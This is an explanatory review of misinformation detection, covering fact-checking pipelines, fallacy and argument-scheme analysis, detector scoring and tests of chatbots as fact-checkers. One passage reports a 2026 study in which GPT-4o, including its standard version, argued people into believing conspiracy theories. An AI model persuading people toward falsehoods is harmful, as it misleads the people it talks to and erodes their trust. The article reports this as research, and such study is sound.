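# Misinformation detection with language models and the role of argument-structure analysis

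## False claims, misleading arguments and fallacies

Misinformation detection is the use of software to find text, images or video that lead people to believe something false or unsupported by the evidence. Much of this work now relies on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce more of it. Early datasets treated the problem as one of checking facts. FEVER, a dataset from 2018, labels each claim as supported by the evidence, refuted by it, or lacking enough evidence to decide. This suits a claim such as "unemployment is at 9%", but it is much less useful for a text whose statements are all true and whose conclusion does not follow from them. Argument-structure analysis is an attempt to handle such texts by identifying the conclusion, the reasons given for it, and whether those reasons support it.

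### True statements that mislead

Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, measures how misleading a message is by the gap between the interpretation it encourages and the interpretation the evidence warrants. By this measure, a message can mislead even if every statement in it is true. Yi's opening example is a post about the Supplemental Poverty Measure, a US government statistic. The post's figures were accurate, so checking the numbers alone would not have flagged it. But it encouraged readers to conclude that Donald Trump's policies had reduced poverty and that Joe Biden's had raised it, while giving little or no attention to the pandemic, the temporary relief programmes that came with it, or the choice of poverty measure.

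Posts like this are common among the messages that fact-checkers investigate. Yi collected 2,216 such messages from 2019 to 2025 and recorded the main way each one misled, for the 2,052 that had one. The largest group, 24.8%, made an unsupported inference, pushing readers towards a causal, predictive or general conclusion that the evidence did not justify. Exaggeration accounted for 22.8%, omission for 17.6%, and fabrication or alteration for 16.1%. Unsupported inference, omission and the use of authentic material in the wrong context can all mislead using only true statements, and together they account for a little over half of the cases.

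Fact-checkers choose what to investigate, so these shares describe the claims they thought worth checking, which may differ considerably from what readers see in a day. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, helped recover the evidence, and human annotators checked labels that a model had proposed. The categories also overlap. Yi explains the poverty post by omission, but it could as easily count as an unsupported inference. News previews are hard to classify for the same reason. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) examines previews that mislead by leaving out background that the full article supplies.

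### An argument and its parts

An invented example shows the problem in a small space:

> Crime rose 12% in the year after the new mayor took office. The mayor's policies have made the city dangerous.

Suppose that the 12% is correct. The first sentence is the premise, the statement that the writer offers as a reason. The second is the conclusion. Between them lies an assumption that the writer never states: that the mayor's policies caused the rise. (There is a smaller one too, that a 12% rise is enough to make a city dangerous. A very safe city could have a 12% rise and still be very safe.)

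The argument structure of a text consists of its premises, its conclusion, what the writer leaves unstated, and how these parts support or attack one another. It matters because objections can target different parts. "Crime actually fell" attacks the premise, while "Crime rose just as much in the neighbouring cities" attacks only the unstated assumption.

Argument mining is the automatic extraction of this structure. Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026), a shared task in which research teams compete on the same data, uses a simple version of it, reducing each argument to one claim and a list of supports. In the sample entry, a commenter claims that Honda is an unreliable and overrated brand. The supports are a friend's Civic that died at 80,000 miles, the commenter's own CR-V, whose transmission failed twice, and a general history of problems with Hondas. The organisers prefer the word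 "support" to "premise" because a support may only partly justify the claim. Even if all of the commenter's stories are true, they are very weak evidence about the brand as a whole.

### Schemes, critical questions and fallacies

Logic textbooks call the mistake in the mayor example *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, "after this, therefore because of this". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* entry describes a closely related mistake, in which someone credits a fall in unemployment to the removal of a gasoline tax two quarters earlier, when new machinery or foreign demand might explain the fall just as well. The entry's working definition of a fallacy is an argument that seems better than it really is.

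Walton (2010), in *Why Fallacies Appear to be Better Arguments Than They Are*, tightened this. On Walton's account a fallacy seems to be a better argument *of its kind* than it is. The added words matter a lot, because many of the named fallacies are bad instances of a form of reasoning that people use perfectly well every day. Such a form is an argument scheme. The scheme for expert opinion, in its simple version, runs as follows:

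- Source E is an expert in a subject that includes proposition A.
- E asserts that A is true.
- Therefore, A is true.

Experts are sometimes wrong, so the conclusion of an argument from expert opinion holds only until something defeats it. Walton lists six critical questions that such an argument must answer: how credible the expert is, whether their expertise is in the right field, what they actually asserted, whether they are personally reliable, whether other experts agree, and whether they have evidence. Anyone may ask about the expert's credibility, field, assertion or evidence, and the argument is in doubt until its proponent answers. A critic who claims that the expert is dishonest or that other experts disagree must give some evidence.

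Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, illustrate the difference with a pair of arguments about climate. One cites a named climatologist. The other makes the same argument and cites a talk-show host. Both use the expert-opinion scheme, but the talk-show host is not an expert on climate, so that argument fails a critical question and commits the fallacy called appeal to authority. The climatologist's version is its matched sound argument: a good argument that uses the same scheme as the fallacy. ("Sound" is looser here than in formal logic. It means that the argument stands up to its critical questions, and its conclusion could still turn out to be wrong.)

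The talk-show host may be right about the climate. A fallacious argument fails to support its conclusion, but the conclusion can still be true. The two arguments are worded much alike, so to tell them apart a reader has to know, or find out, who the cited people are. According to Walton, people fall for the bad version because they take a mental shortcut, roughly "an expert said it, so it is true", and skip the questions. The shortcut often serves people well under time pressure, which is part of why the bad cases get through.

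The mayor example belongs to another scheme, the argument from correlation to cause. Demollin (2021), in *The argument from correlation to cause in science communication*, explains that such an argument needs more than a correlation. The causal link must be plausible, the two things must not share a common cause, and the supposed effect must not be the real cause. Another critical question is whether the correlation is due to chance. In the mayor example, 12% might be ordinary year-to-year variation in crime figures, or a recession might have raised crime across the whole region. Crime might also have been climbing for years, and voters might have elected a new mayor because of it.

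If the writer had good answers to these questions, the step from the figures to the policies would be reasonable. Demollin, following Walton, holds that an argument that leaves a critical question open is not automatically fallacious, because further investigation may answer it. This is a problem for software that is given only the two sentences, because they do not contain the answers. *Skeptik* (2025), a tool that flags fallacies in online news, specifies for each type of fallacy whether the article alone is enough to identify it or outside information is needed.

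### Detectors and their scores

A detector is any automated system that flags text as misleading or fallacious. Singh and colleagues tested the two main kinds, one of which is a smaller model trained on labelled examples. For this kind, they trained ModernBERT, which is small enough to run on a laptop's graphics chip, on CoCoLoFa, a collection of comments on news articles, each labelled with one of eight fallacies or "none". Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its labels match those in the collection as closely as possible. The trained model then gives every comment one of these nine labels, even if the comment's real fault is not among them.

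The other kind is a large language model that receives written instructions and no labelled examples. Singh and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B. They first listed the eight fallacies and asked for one label, or "none". In a second version they asked only whether the argument committed a logical fallacy, and this change in wording altered how the models treated sound arguments. The two versions correspond to naming a fallacy and detecting one, and a system can do one much better than the other.

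Researchers score detectors with a few standard measures. To illustrate them, suppose a detector reads 100 arguments, of which 20 are fallacious and 80 are sound.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Fallacious (20) | 16 | 4 |
| Sound (80) | 8 | 72 |

Precision is the share of flags that are right: 16 of 24, or 67%. Recall is the share of fallacies that the detector finds: 16 of 20, or 80%. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

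F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73

The false-positive rate is the share of sound arguments that the detector wrongly flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. When there are several labels, researchers often report macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all the labels and so gives a rare label the same weight as a common one.

F1 and the false-positive rate can give quite different impressions of the detector, because precision, recall and F1 don't count the 72 sound arguments that it correctly passed. If the test had contained only 10 sound arguments and the detector had flagged 8 of them, F1 would still be 0.73, but the false-positive rate would be 80%. Precision also depends on how common fallacies are. With its original recall and false-positive rate, the detector would produce 16 correct flags and 98 wrong ones on 1,000 comments of which 20 were fallacious, a precision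 of 14%.

The false-positive rate is also limited because it depends on which sound arguments the test includes. A detector that correctly passes off-topic remarks and bare opinions may still flag the argument involving the climatologist.

### Trust in the text and trust in the detector

A detector helps or harms through its effect on what readers believe, so the subject requires an account of trust. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) distinguish trust, an attitude of the user, from trustworthiness, a property of the system. A system is trustworthy with respect to a given "contract" if it can fulfil it. Users trust the system if they believe it can do so and accept the risk of being wrong. Their trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted otherwise.

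Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who trusts a model because its interface looks polished. If the model's predictions got worse but the interface stayed the same, this user's trust would not change, so it was never warranted. They propose a similar experiment that measures trust before and after changing the model's actual quality. By their strict definition, even trust in a good model is unwarranted if users trust it for the wrong reason. For most purposes, it is enough to call trust unwarranted when the actual reliability of the text or tool does not justify it.

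The idea of a contract applies to the mayor example. A tool that looks up crime statistics may be entirely trustworthy for checking the 12% figure but unable to check whether the mayor caused the change. A reader who believes the conclusion because "figures verified" appears beside the text is wrongly trusting the tool to check the causal claim too.

That reader also trusts the text too much, but the two errors do not always occur together. A reader may believe the mayor text without using a detector. Or a detector may wrongly flag the climatologist's argument, and the reader may reject a good argument as a result. Accepting a system's output when it is wrong is called overreliance, and here it lowers trust in the text. A missing warning can also mislead. According to the literature review in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study of labels on images, some research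 finds an "implied truth effect", in which people trust unlabelled content more when other content carries warning labels, because they assume the unlabelled content has passed a check.

The same review describes warnings that reduced belief in misinformation but also made people more suspicious of authentic information. Discernment, the difference between how much people believe true content and how much they believe false content, is therefore a better measure of whether a warning works than belief in false content alone. Discernment does not improve when people become equally suspicious of everything.

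### Four positions

Researchers disagree about what to do with a text like the mayor's. Some would compare it with the crime figures and with what happened in comparable cities. Others would check the reasoning, arguing that the figure is correct and the mistake is in the step from it to the policies. A third group thinks readers most need to know why the text misleads, because a verdict alone wouldn't help them judge the next text. Some distrust fallacy labels altogether, because arguments from experts or from correlations are often reasonable, and a system that looks for fallacies may teach people to dismiss good arguments by calling them fallacies.

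These positions can be combined, and experiments can address much of the disagreement between them. They could test whether a detector can distinguish a fallacy from its matched sound argument or only recognises the scheme, and whether it does better when someone first lays out the premises, the conclusion and the unstated assumption. Experiments with readers could measure whether an explanation helps them notice when the detector is wrong or makes the wrong verdict more convincing. They could also test whether readers would do better if they learned to ask the critical questions themselves instead of receiving a verdict.

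## The case for checking claims against evidence

Professional fact-checkers and the researchers who build software for them think the main job is to establish what is true. Full Fact (2025), a British fact-checking charity, calls itself impartial but refuses to be impartial about "the proposition that facts matter".

Supporters of checking claims against evidence argue that a false premise gives its conclusion no support, however sound the rest of the argument is, so somebody has to check the premises anyway. Much of what looks like checking reasoning is also really checking facts. A search can show in seconds whether the person cited in a climate argument is a climatologist or a talk-show host. In the mayor example, the crime figures for neighbouring cities would show whether the rise was local. A system that reads only the text cannot answer such questions.

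Comparing misleading messages with the record is also enough to expose many of them. In Yi's collection, the main fault was exaggeration, fabrication or alteration in almost 39% of cases.

Fact-checkers also face problems of volume and speed. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) puts the world's output at about 110,000 fact-checks a year from more than 400 organisations, or roughly one per organisation per working day. A false post can collect 95% of its views within 24 hours. Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026), in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, add that a single verdict can take hours or days, and that fact-checkers choose their claims without any formal procedure. They cite a finding that Snopes and PolitiFact, two American fact-checking sites, matched on only 6.5% of claims between 2016 and 2022. They see this as poor coordination, though it also means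 the two sites rarely duplicated work. The supply of fakes is also growing. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated false content now makes up nearly a quarter of what the charity checks.

### From a claim to a verdict

Automated fact-checking copies the steps that journalists take. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) sets out these steps for an annual competition in which research teams build systems for parts of the process.

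The process begins with choosing a claim. Most sentences in a speech or a post are not worth checking, and experts have repeatedly told the organisers that help with this choice matters to them. Fact-checkers around the world already use Full Fact's software every day to find claims to check. In the mayor text, such a system would probably pick out the 12% figure, because anyone can look it up.

Next, the fact-checker searches for earlier fact-checks, since people keep repeating false claims in new words. If nobody has checked the claim before, the fact-checker looks for evidence. This can be hard because people online write things like "Stanford study shows that vaccines don't work" without giving a link. In one of the 2026 tasks, systems must find the paper that such a post refers to in a pool of candidates, using 15,699 English pairs of posts and papers as training data. A system scores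 1 for ranking the right paper first, 1/2 for ranking it second, and so on down to fifth place, and 0 for anything lower. Finding the source matters most when nobody has published a refutation, because the fact-checker can still check whether the study was sound and whether it found what the post claims.

A language model usually weighs the evidence and gives the verdict. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) splits this work into small stages for Qwen3-4B, a model far smaller than the ones in commercial chatbots. The model plans web searches, summarises the results, combines the summaries and searches again before giving a verdict. It reached 76.4% accuracy on AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims from fact-checking sites, and beat earlier systems that used the much larger Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o. This is decent evidence that the procedure matters as well as the model.

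Claims with numbers are still harder to check than claims without them, and Struß and colleagues note that numbers also make a claim look more credible. Their task on numerical and temporal claims supplies 20 chains of reasoning for each claim, all written by GPT-4o mini. Competitors must train a model to rank the chains that lead to the correct verdict highest. The organisers score both the ranking and the final verdict.

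The last step in fact-checking is to justify the verdict, which CheckThat! made a separate task in 2026. The system receives the claim, the verdict and the evidence, and must write a full article with citations. Automatic measures test whether the article agrees with one written by an expert, whether each cited source backs the statement attached to it, and how much of the evidence the article cites. In the organisers' earlier evaluations, articles by language models lagged well behind those of experts, mainly because the models failed to build coherent arguments from the evidence to the verdict. Fact-checking therefore also depends on argument, which is the part that models have done worst. *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025) presents QRAFT, a system in which language models draft an article and then question one another about it. It also reports that professional fact-checkers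 generally don't trust AI to take over the writing completely.

### RealTiCheck

Arya and colleagues built RealTiCheck to address three complaints about earlier tools: most need specialist skill to run, most handle only one step of fact-checking, and few have been tested on claims from the same day's news. The system handles every step from claim to verdict, using language models and ordinary web search.

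Sprawdzam To's *AI szuka dowodów dla dziennikarzy. Jak wypadła w teście?* (2026), an article on a Polish fact-checking site, describes a program that writes five different questions for each claim, some of them meant to find evidence against it. The program takes the first ten search results for each question, splits the articles into passages, and judges whether the passages support the claim. It returns "supported" if the share of supporting evidence reaches a set threshold, and "not supported" otherwise. Deepak Kumar, one of the developers, stresses that the verdict is about the evidence in the sources and does not establish whether the claim is true.

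On benchmark datasets, RealTiCheck reached a macro-F1 of 0.81, better than comparable earlier systems. Restricting the evidence to mainstream news improved macro-F1 by 5.9%, restricting it to relevant documents improved it by 14.7%, and doing both improved it by 19.1%, so most of the gain came from removing irrelevant pages. Judging claims by the majority of the evidence often did worse than using other thresholds.

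Benchmarks contain old claims that sources on the web settled long ago. For a harder test, Arya and colleagues hired seven professional fact-checkers for six days and had them check 174 claims, each less than 24 hours old. Two fact-checkers judged each claim on the evidence then available, and a third stepped in when they disagreed. This happened for 47 claims (27%), and no program can agree with the professionals much more often than they agree with each other.

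With the threshold at 75%, RealTiCheck's "supported" verdicts had a precision of 0.88. With the threshold at 25%, the F1 score for "supported" was 0.83. On the 127 claims where the two fact-checkers agreed from the start, F1 rose to 0.87. (The university's press release announced 87% agreement with fact-checkers. Sprawdzam To points out that the nearest figure in the study is this F1 score, for the easier claims only.)

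These are good numbers for confirming claims, but they make the program look better at detecting misinformation than it is. The F1 score for "supported" does not count the unsupported claims that the program correctly identifies. If fact-checkers had found support for seven claims in ten, a program that always answered "supported" would have scored 0.82. The "not supported" verdict is the one that matters for detection, because it is the closest thing RealTiCheck has to a flag, and its results were poor. Sprawdzam To reports that, at one setting, the fact-checkers found support for seven out of ten claims that the program called "not supported", while 84% of its "supported" verdicts matched theirs.

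Fresh claims are hard to check partly because the decisive document may appear soon after the check. That can't be the whole explanation, since the fact-checkers also had only what was available at the time. The program probably often failed to find the evidence or to recognise it.

It can also make the reverse mistake. Arya and colleagues describe passages that fit the topic but confirm only part of a claim. Sprawdzam To illustrates this with a claim about how many people attended a protest and an article that confirms the protest but gives no number. The test covered only English text and American sources.

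### Chatbots, search engines and agents in use

Few readers will ever run a research pipeline, but many already ask a chatbot. Full Fact's annual report (2026) warns that people increasingly receive automated summaries instead of weighing sources themselves. The measured performance of these summaries depends heavily on who tests them.

The most encouraging result comes from NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a test the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. They took 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral ("did this happen?") and the other assumed the falsehood was true ("why did this happen?"). In July 2026 NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots, all with web access. NPR counted an answer as a success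 only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, accurately analysed the premise or sources in the body, and reached the right conclusion.

On average the chatbots succeeded about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NPR also counted how often each tool failed to challenge the falsehood at all. A search engine failed in this way if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Chatbots failed in this way less often than search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often, though Google's debunked most of the narratives while Microsoft Bing's failed on most.

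Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use and that many of the "failed" answers had useful context and links. The objection has some merit. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to a French magazine that never published it, but noted in its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count this as a success. A reader who stopped at the second paragraph would have been misinformed, so the strict rule seems right.

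Full Fact (2026) reported much worse results in August. Over five months, its staff asked versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok about the fake and misleading content they were investigating, and recorded 39 major errors, mostly on images and video. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok and ChatGPT all classified an AI-generated picture of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission as real. Grok and ChatGPT misidentified a fire in Glasgow as one in Tel Aviv. Some errors persisted after Full Fact published its checks, and both Gemini 2.5 models still classified the Artemis picture as real.

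Models also struggled with political claims in plain text. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to predict PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 claims spanning 18 years, on a six-grade scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". According to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, the models did poorly even with reasoning and web search, and needed curated evidence to do well. That evidence was summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, which came close to giving the models the answer.

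At the other extreme, *Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026) describes a fact-checking agent, a program in which a language model works through many steps by itself. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, built the agent and tuned it on a couple of hundred examples. In November he ran it overnight on 82 new photos from the social network X. One supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children buying a video game in 2004. The agent found an interview that dated their first meeting to around 2009. It also identified green Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them and found the publisher's announcement that the Xbox edition would go on sale in June 2005. For a picture of the wrestler John Cena in a red dress, it found the original photograph, taken on a film set in Melbourne, and matched the truck's taillight and the pattern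 on the wall in the two images.

Caulfield calls the agent's 82 checks brilliant and expects every fact-checker to be supervising a similar process by mid-2027. But he built and graded the agent himself, gives no error rate, and says its work still needs human validation.

### Why the results differ

| Test | Task | Access to evidence | Age of the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | Answer questions about known falsehoods | Live web | Up to about seven months |
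| Full Fact | Identify images, videos and claims | Models' programming interface | Current, before and after a published check |
| DeVerna and colleagues | Choose one of six ratings | None, web search or curated summaries | Up to 18 years |
| Caulfield | Investigate photos in many steps | Web search by a purpose-built agent | New posts, some with old images |
| Arya and colleagues | Decide whether sources support a claim | Web search, news sources | Under 24 hours |

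The age of a claim affects what a search can find about it. NewsGuard had already written a fact-check of every narrative in the NPR test. A working paper by Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often where reliable sources are scarce and questionable ones are common. Wack and others also found that fact-checking articles in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers. Caulfield's agent, too, often relied on older fact-checks. Much of these tools' success therefore depends on the work of human fact-checkers, and a claim that nobody has yet examined is much harder to check.

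Search access can both help and hurt a chatbot's accuracy. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* found that between August 2024 and August 2025, as chatbots gained live search, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to 0%, while the share of answers repeating false information almost doubled, to 35%. The 2026 results are better, but the questions and scoring were different, so the change is only a rough measure of progress. Results also depend on how a test scores refusals to answer. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often refused to answer.

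The tasks differ in difficulty. To identify where a video of a fire came from, a system has to match it to footage from elsewhere, and text searches are of limited help. Caulfield's agent faced the same sort of material as Full Fact's chatbots, but it had a procedure designed for images and many steps in which to use it. Choosing among six ratings is hard for a different reason, because the line between neighbouring grades is partly a matter of judgement. The professionals in the RealTiCheck study disagreed on more than a quarter of claims, even though their question was simpler. Full Fact's 39 errors are a count and NPR's three-quarters is a rate, so comparing them doesn't show which chatbots were more reliable.

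### Whether facts change minds

An accurate verdict is of little use if people ignore it. Fact-checkers have often heard that people believe conspiracy theories for emotional or social reasons, and that evidence won't change their minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested this with 2,190 Americans in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. A control group chatted with the model about an unrelated topic.

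Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, so someone who started at 80 out of 100 would end up at about 64 and still believe it. The effect was just as large two months later. The dialogues worked even on people who said the belief was important to their identity. They did not reduce belief in conspiracies that had really happened, which suggests that the model wasn't simply talking people out of whatever they had said. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 99.2% true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

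Facts may not be the only reason a chatbot persuades people, since it is also patient and polite, it adapts to the person, and some people may regard a machine as neutral. The same three researchers tested this in a follow-up, *Just the Facts* (2025), by changing the model's instructions to remove one element at a time. The dialogues still worked after most of these changes, but they failed when the model had to persuade without facts and evidence. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models Reduce Conspiracy Beliefs Even When the AI Is Perceived as Human*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to a human expert, and others that they were talking to an AI. This made no significant difference, and neither did giving the model a more human tone.

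Together these experiments are the best evidence for the fact-checkers' view of readers, but they do not show that people respond only to true facts. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. A version without safety restrictions raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and the standard version did nearly the same. Instructing the model to use only accurate information sharply reduced its ability to promote the theories. Fact-checkers can take this as an argument for their work, because if people are persuaded by whatever looks like evidence, somebody has to check that it is sound.

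### When every stated fact is correct

Opponents of this position mainly object that checking a claim can leave a misleading conclusion unchallenged. If the text about the mayor goes through the pipeline, the system selects the claim that crime rose 12%, finds the police statistics, returns "supported" and writes a justification with a link to the source. Every step has worked, but the reader still believes that the mayor made the city dangerous. Such cases appear to be common, based on Yi's figures.

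Fact-checkers can reply that they have never limited themselves to isolated figures. PolitiFact's "Half True" rating exists partly for statements that are accurate but leave out important details, and AVeriTeC has a label that covers cherry-picked evidence. On this view, "the mayor's policies caused the rise" is one more claim to check, and the fact-checker should look at comparable cities and the years before the election.

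That is sound advice for a person, but it is harder for software to follow because the argument assumes the causal claim without stating it. The one sentence that hints at the claim, that the policies "have made the city dangerous", looks enough like an opinion that a filter could skip it. If the system did pick it up, a web search would mostly return people asserting or denying it, and the verdict would probably be "not supported", the one that RealTiCheck most often got wrong. Someone has to notice that the argument depends on this assumption before anyone can check it against the evidence.

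## The case for checking the reasoning

The case for using software to check reasoning depends on how much harm texts do when they pass a fact-check but still mislead. The best estimate of that harm comes from a study of Facebook.

### True stories about vaccines

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand published the study in *Science* in 2024. They asked how much links on Facebook had discouraged Americans from getting vaccinated against COVID-19 during the first three months of the rollout, January to March 2021. They assumed that a link's impact depends on how persuasive it is to someone who sees it and on how many people see it.

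MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes how researchers measured persuasion with randomised experiments. They showed thousands of survey participants the headlines of 130 vaccine stories, some from mainstream outlets and some known to be misinformation, and measured how each headline changed people's intention to get vaccinated. A separate group rated the headlines for plausibility, political leaning and other attributes. The one attribute that reliably predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad for your health. The researchers used these results to predict the effect of each of the 13,206 vaccine links that circulated widely on Facebook, and combined each prediction with the number of people who saw the link.

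Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation did more damage per view than unflagged links, but few people saw them. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports that false claims lowered the intention to vaccinate by 1.5 percentage points. Flagged links received 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views, or 0.3%. That is one view for every 27 of Facebook's roughly 233 million American users, so the average loss was roughly 0.05 points per user, the figure the researchers report. Unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered the intention to vaccinate by 2.28 points per user, 46 times as much.

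The most-viewed link was a Chicago Tribune story with a headline that began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine". It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together. The headline was true, and the article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people on social media never click through to the article. Readers of the headline learned that the death had followed the vaccination and inferred that the vaccine had caused it, just as they would infer a cause from the mayor's crime figures. Allen gives a political example in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024). The most popular story on Facebook before the 2020 US election was about military ballots found in the trash, most of them votes for Donald Trump. The headline left out that there were nine ballots, seven of them for Trump.

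The 46-fold gap rests on predictions for 13,206 links from experiments on 130 headlines, and the experiments measured intentions, which people don't always act on. (Allen describes the estimate that three million more Americans might have been vaccinated as back-of-the-envelope.) Some of the unflagged links probably contained falsehoods that no fact-checker had checked, and some may have given readers a fair reason to hesitate, so misleading inferences are only part of what the figure measures. But even if they accounted for just a tenth of the unflagged links' effect, they would still have done more than four times the damage of the flagged falsehoods.

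Allen and Rand argue in Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away 'Fake News'* that research misses most of the problem because it favors claims that have already been debunked, which researchers can call false without being accused of bias. They add that the usual advice to judge a story by its source may backfire when a misleading story comes from a source people rightly trust.

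### Reason-checking

Visser, Lawrence and Reed had already proposed a remedy in *Reason-Checking Fake News* (2020). They argue that a writer can reach a false conclusion from true statements through biased or defective reasoning, so fact-checking should be supplemented with what they call reason-checking. This means checking whether the reasons in a text are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient for it. The report of the doctor's death was acceptable because it was true, and it was relevant because a death soon after an injection bears on whether the injection is safe. But one death among the millions of people vaccinated that winter is nowhere near sufficient.

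Visser and colleagues put the idea into practice in the Evidence Toolkit, an online tool for 16- to 18-year-olds, commissioned by the BBC and launched in March 2018. A student using it identifies the main claim of a news article and the reasons for it, then classifies each reason. A reason based on opinion, for instance, might come from an expert, from popular sentiment or from personal experience. The student then answers critical questions specific to each type of reason to decide how confident to be in the claim. The student also looks for objections that the article concedes, often after a phrase such as "admittedly" or "on the other hand". Experts had analysed five articles in advance. Students could also choose other articles from the BBC News archive, and argument-mining software picked out the claims and reasons in those.

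Of the users who chose to give feedback, 84% said the tools helped them check the reliability of news, and 75% said the toolkit made them think more deeply about the topic. Visser and colleagues do not report testing whether students judged articles better afterwards.

They also left open how often misleading news contains faulty reasoning. In *Developing Fake News Immunity*, Musi, Aloumpi and colleagues (2022) studied this in 1,135 COVID-19 stories that five English-language fact-checkers had examined in the first half of 2020. About 44% were completely false, 9% were true and 46% (526 stories) were somewhere in between. After 90 minutes of training, two undergraduates assigned one of ten fallacies to each of the 526, and a specialist in rhetoric settled their disagreements. The specialist removed four stories from the group and found a fallacy in each of the other 522. The most common were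 evading the burden of proof (not giving adequate evidence) and cherry picking, followed by hasty generalisation and vague language. Causal fallacies were much rarer.

Musi and colleagues think that readers learn more from a fallacy label than from a rating. A fact-checker gave an "incorrect" rating to a story claiming that the flu shot causes false positives on COVID-19 tests. The researchers classify the story as *post hoc*, because finding coronavirus in some people who had had the flu shot does not show that the shot was responsible. With the rating, readers know to reject this claim, but the label identifies the faulty step in the reasoning, which they may recognise in the next story.

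In *From fallacies to semi-fake news*, Musi and Reed (2022) use "semi-fake news" to mean stories that contain bad arguments but no fabrication. One of their examples is a headline on the technology site Gizmodo, which reported that a teenager had died of COVID-19 after a clinic denied him treatment because he had no insurance. The claim came from a mayor, who later retracted it. The teenager's family had insurance, and he had received emergency care. Musi and Reed label this a false cause but find it hard to blame the journalists, since urgent-care clinics can legally turn away uninsured patients and the story could easily have been true. The example is a problem for a purely textual approach, because the headline's reasoning would have looked the same if the boy had been uninsured.

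The finding that every in-between story contained a fallacy is also weaker than it sounds. The annotators worked only on stories that fact-checkers had already found misleading, and they had the fact-checkers' comments. The researchers didn't look for fallacies in the true stories, so the result can't show that fallacies distinguish misleading news from sound news. The two student annotators also chose the same option for only 270 of the 526 stories. Musi and colleagues report a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The smaller study by Musi and Reed, on stories from the fact-checking site Snopes, reached 0.41.

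### Working through the mayor text

People who check reasoning go through a text in a fixed order, and the mayor example is short enough to show every step:

> Crime rose 12% in the year after the new mayor took office. The mayor's policies have made the city dangerous.

The procedure starts by splitting the text into single statements. The first sentence contains one, about the 12% rise. The second contains two, that the city is dangerous and that the mayor's policies made it dangerous.

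The next step is to identify the conclusion. A common test is to put "therefore" between the sentences and see whether the result makes sense, but here it makes sense in either order. "Crime rose, therefore the policies have made the city dangerous" is an argument, while "the policies have made the city dangerous, therefore crime rose" only explains the rise. In that case, the conclusion is the statement a reader would be more likely to doubt. Anyone can look up the 12%, so the writer must be using it to support the claim about the policies.

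The unstated premise is harder to identify because several candidates could fill the gap. "Whenever crime rises after a mayor takes office, the mayor caused it" would make the argument valid, but it's so absurd that the writer surely doesn't believe it, and refuting it would only refute a straw man. "A mayor's policies can affect crime" is true but too weak to yield the conclusion. The fair choice is the weakest premise that does yield it, which is roughly that this rise would not have happened without these policies.

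Once that is written out, the argument clearly fits the correlation-to-cause scheme, although the text covers only one city and one year, which is strictly less than a correlation. Each of the scheme's critical questions then becomes a request for specific information.

| Critical question | What the text provides | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Could the timing be chance? | One year's change | Yearly changes in crime over the past decade or two |
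| Did something else cause the rise? | No comparison | Crime in neighbouring cities over the same months |
| Did the rise come first? | Nothing from before the election | Monthly figures from the years before |
| Is there a plausible way for the policies to cause it? | No policy is named | What the mayor changed, when, and which crimes rose |

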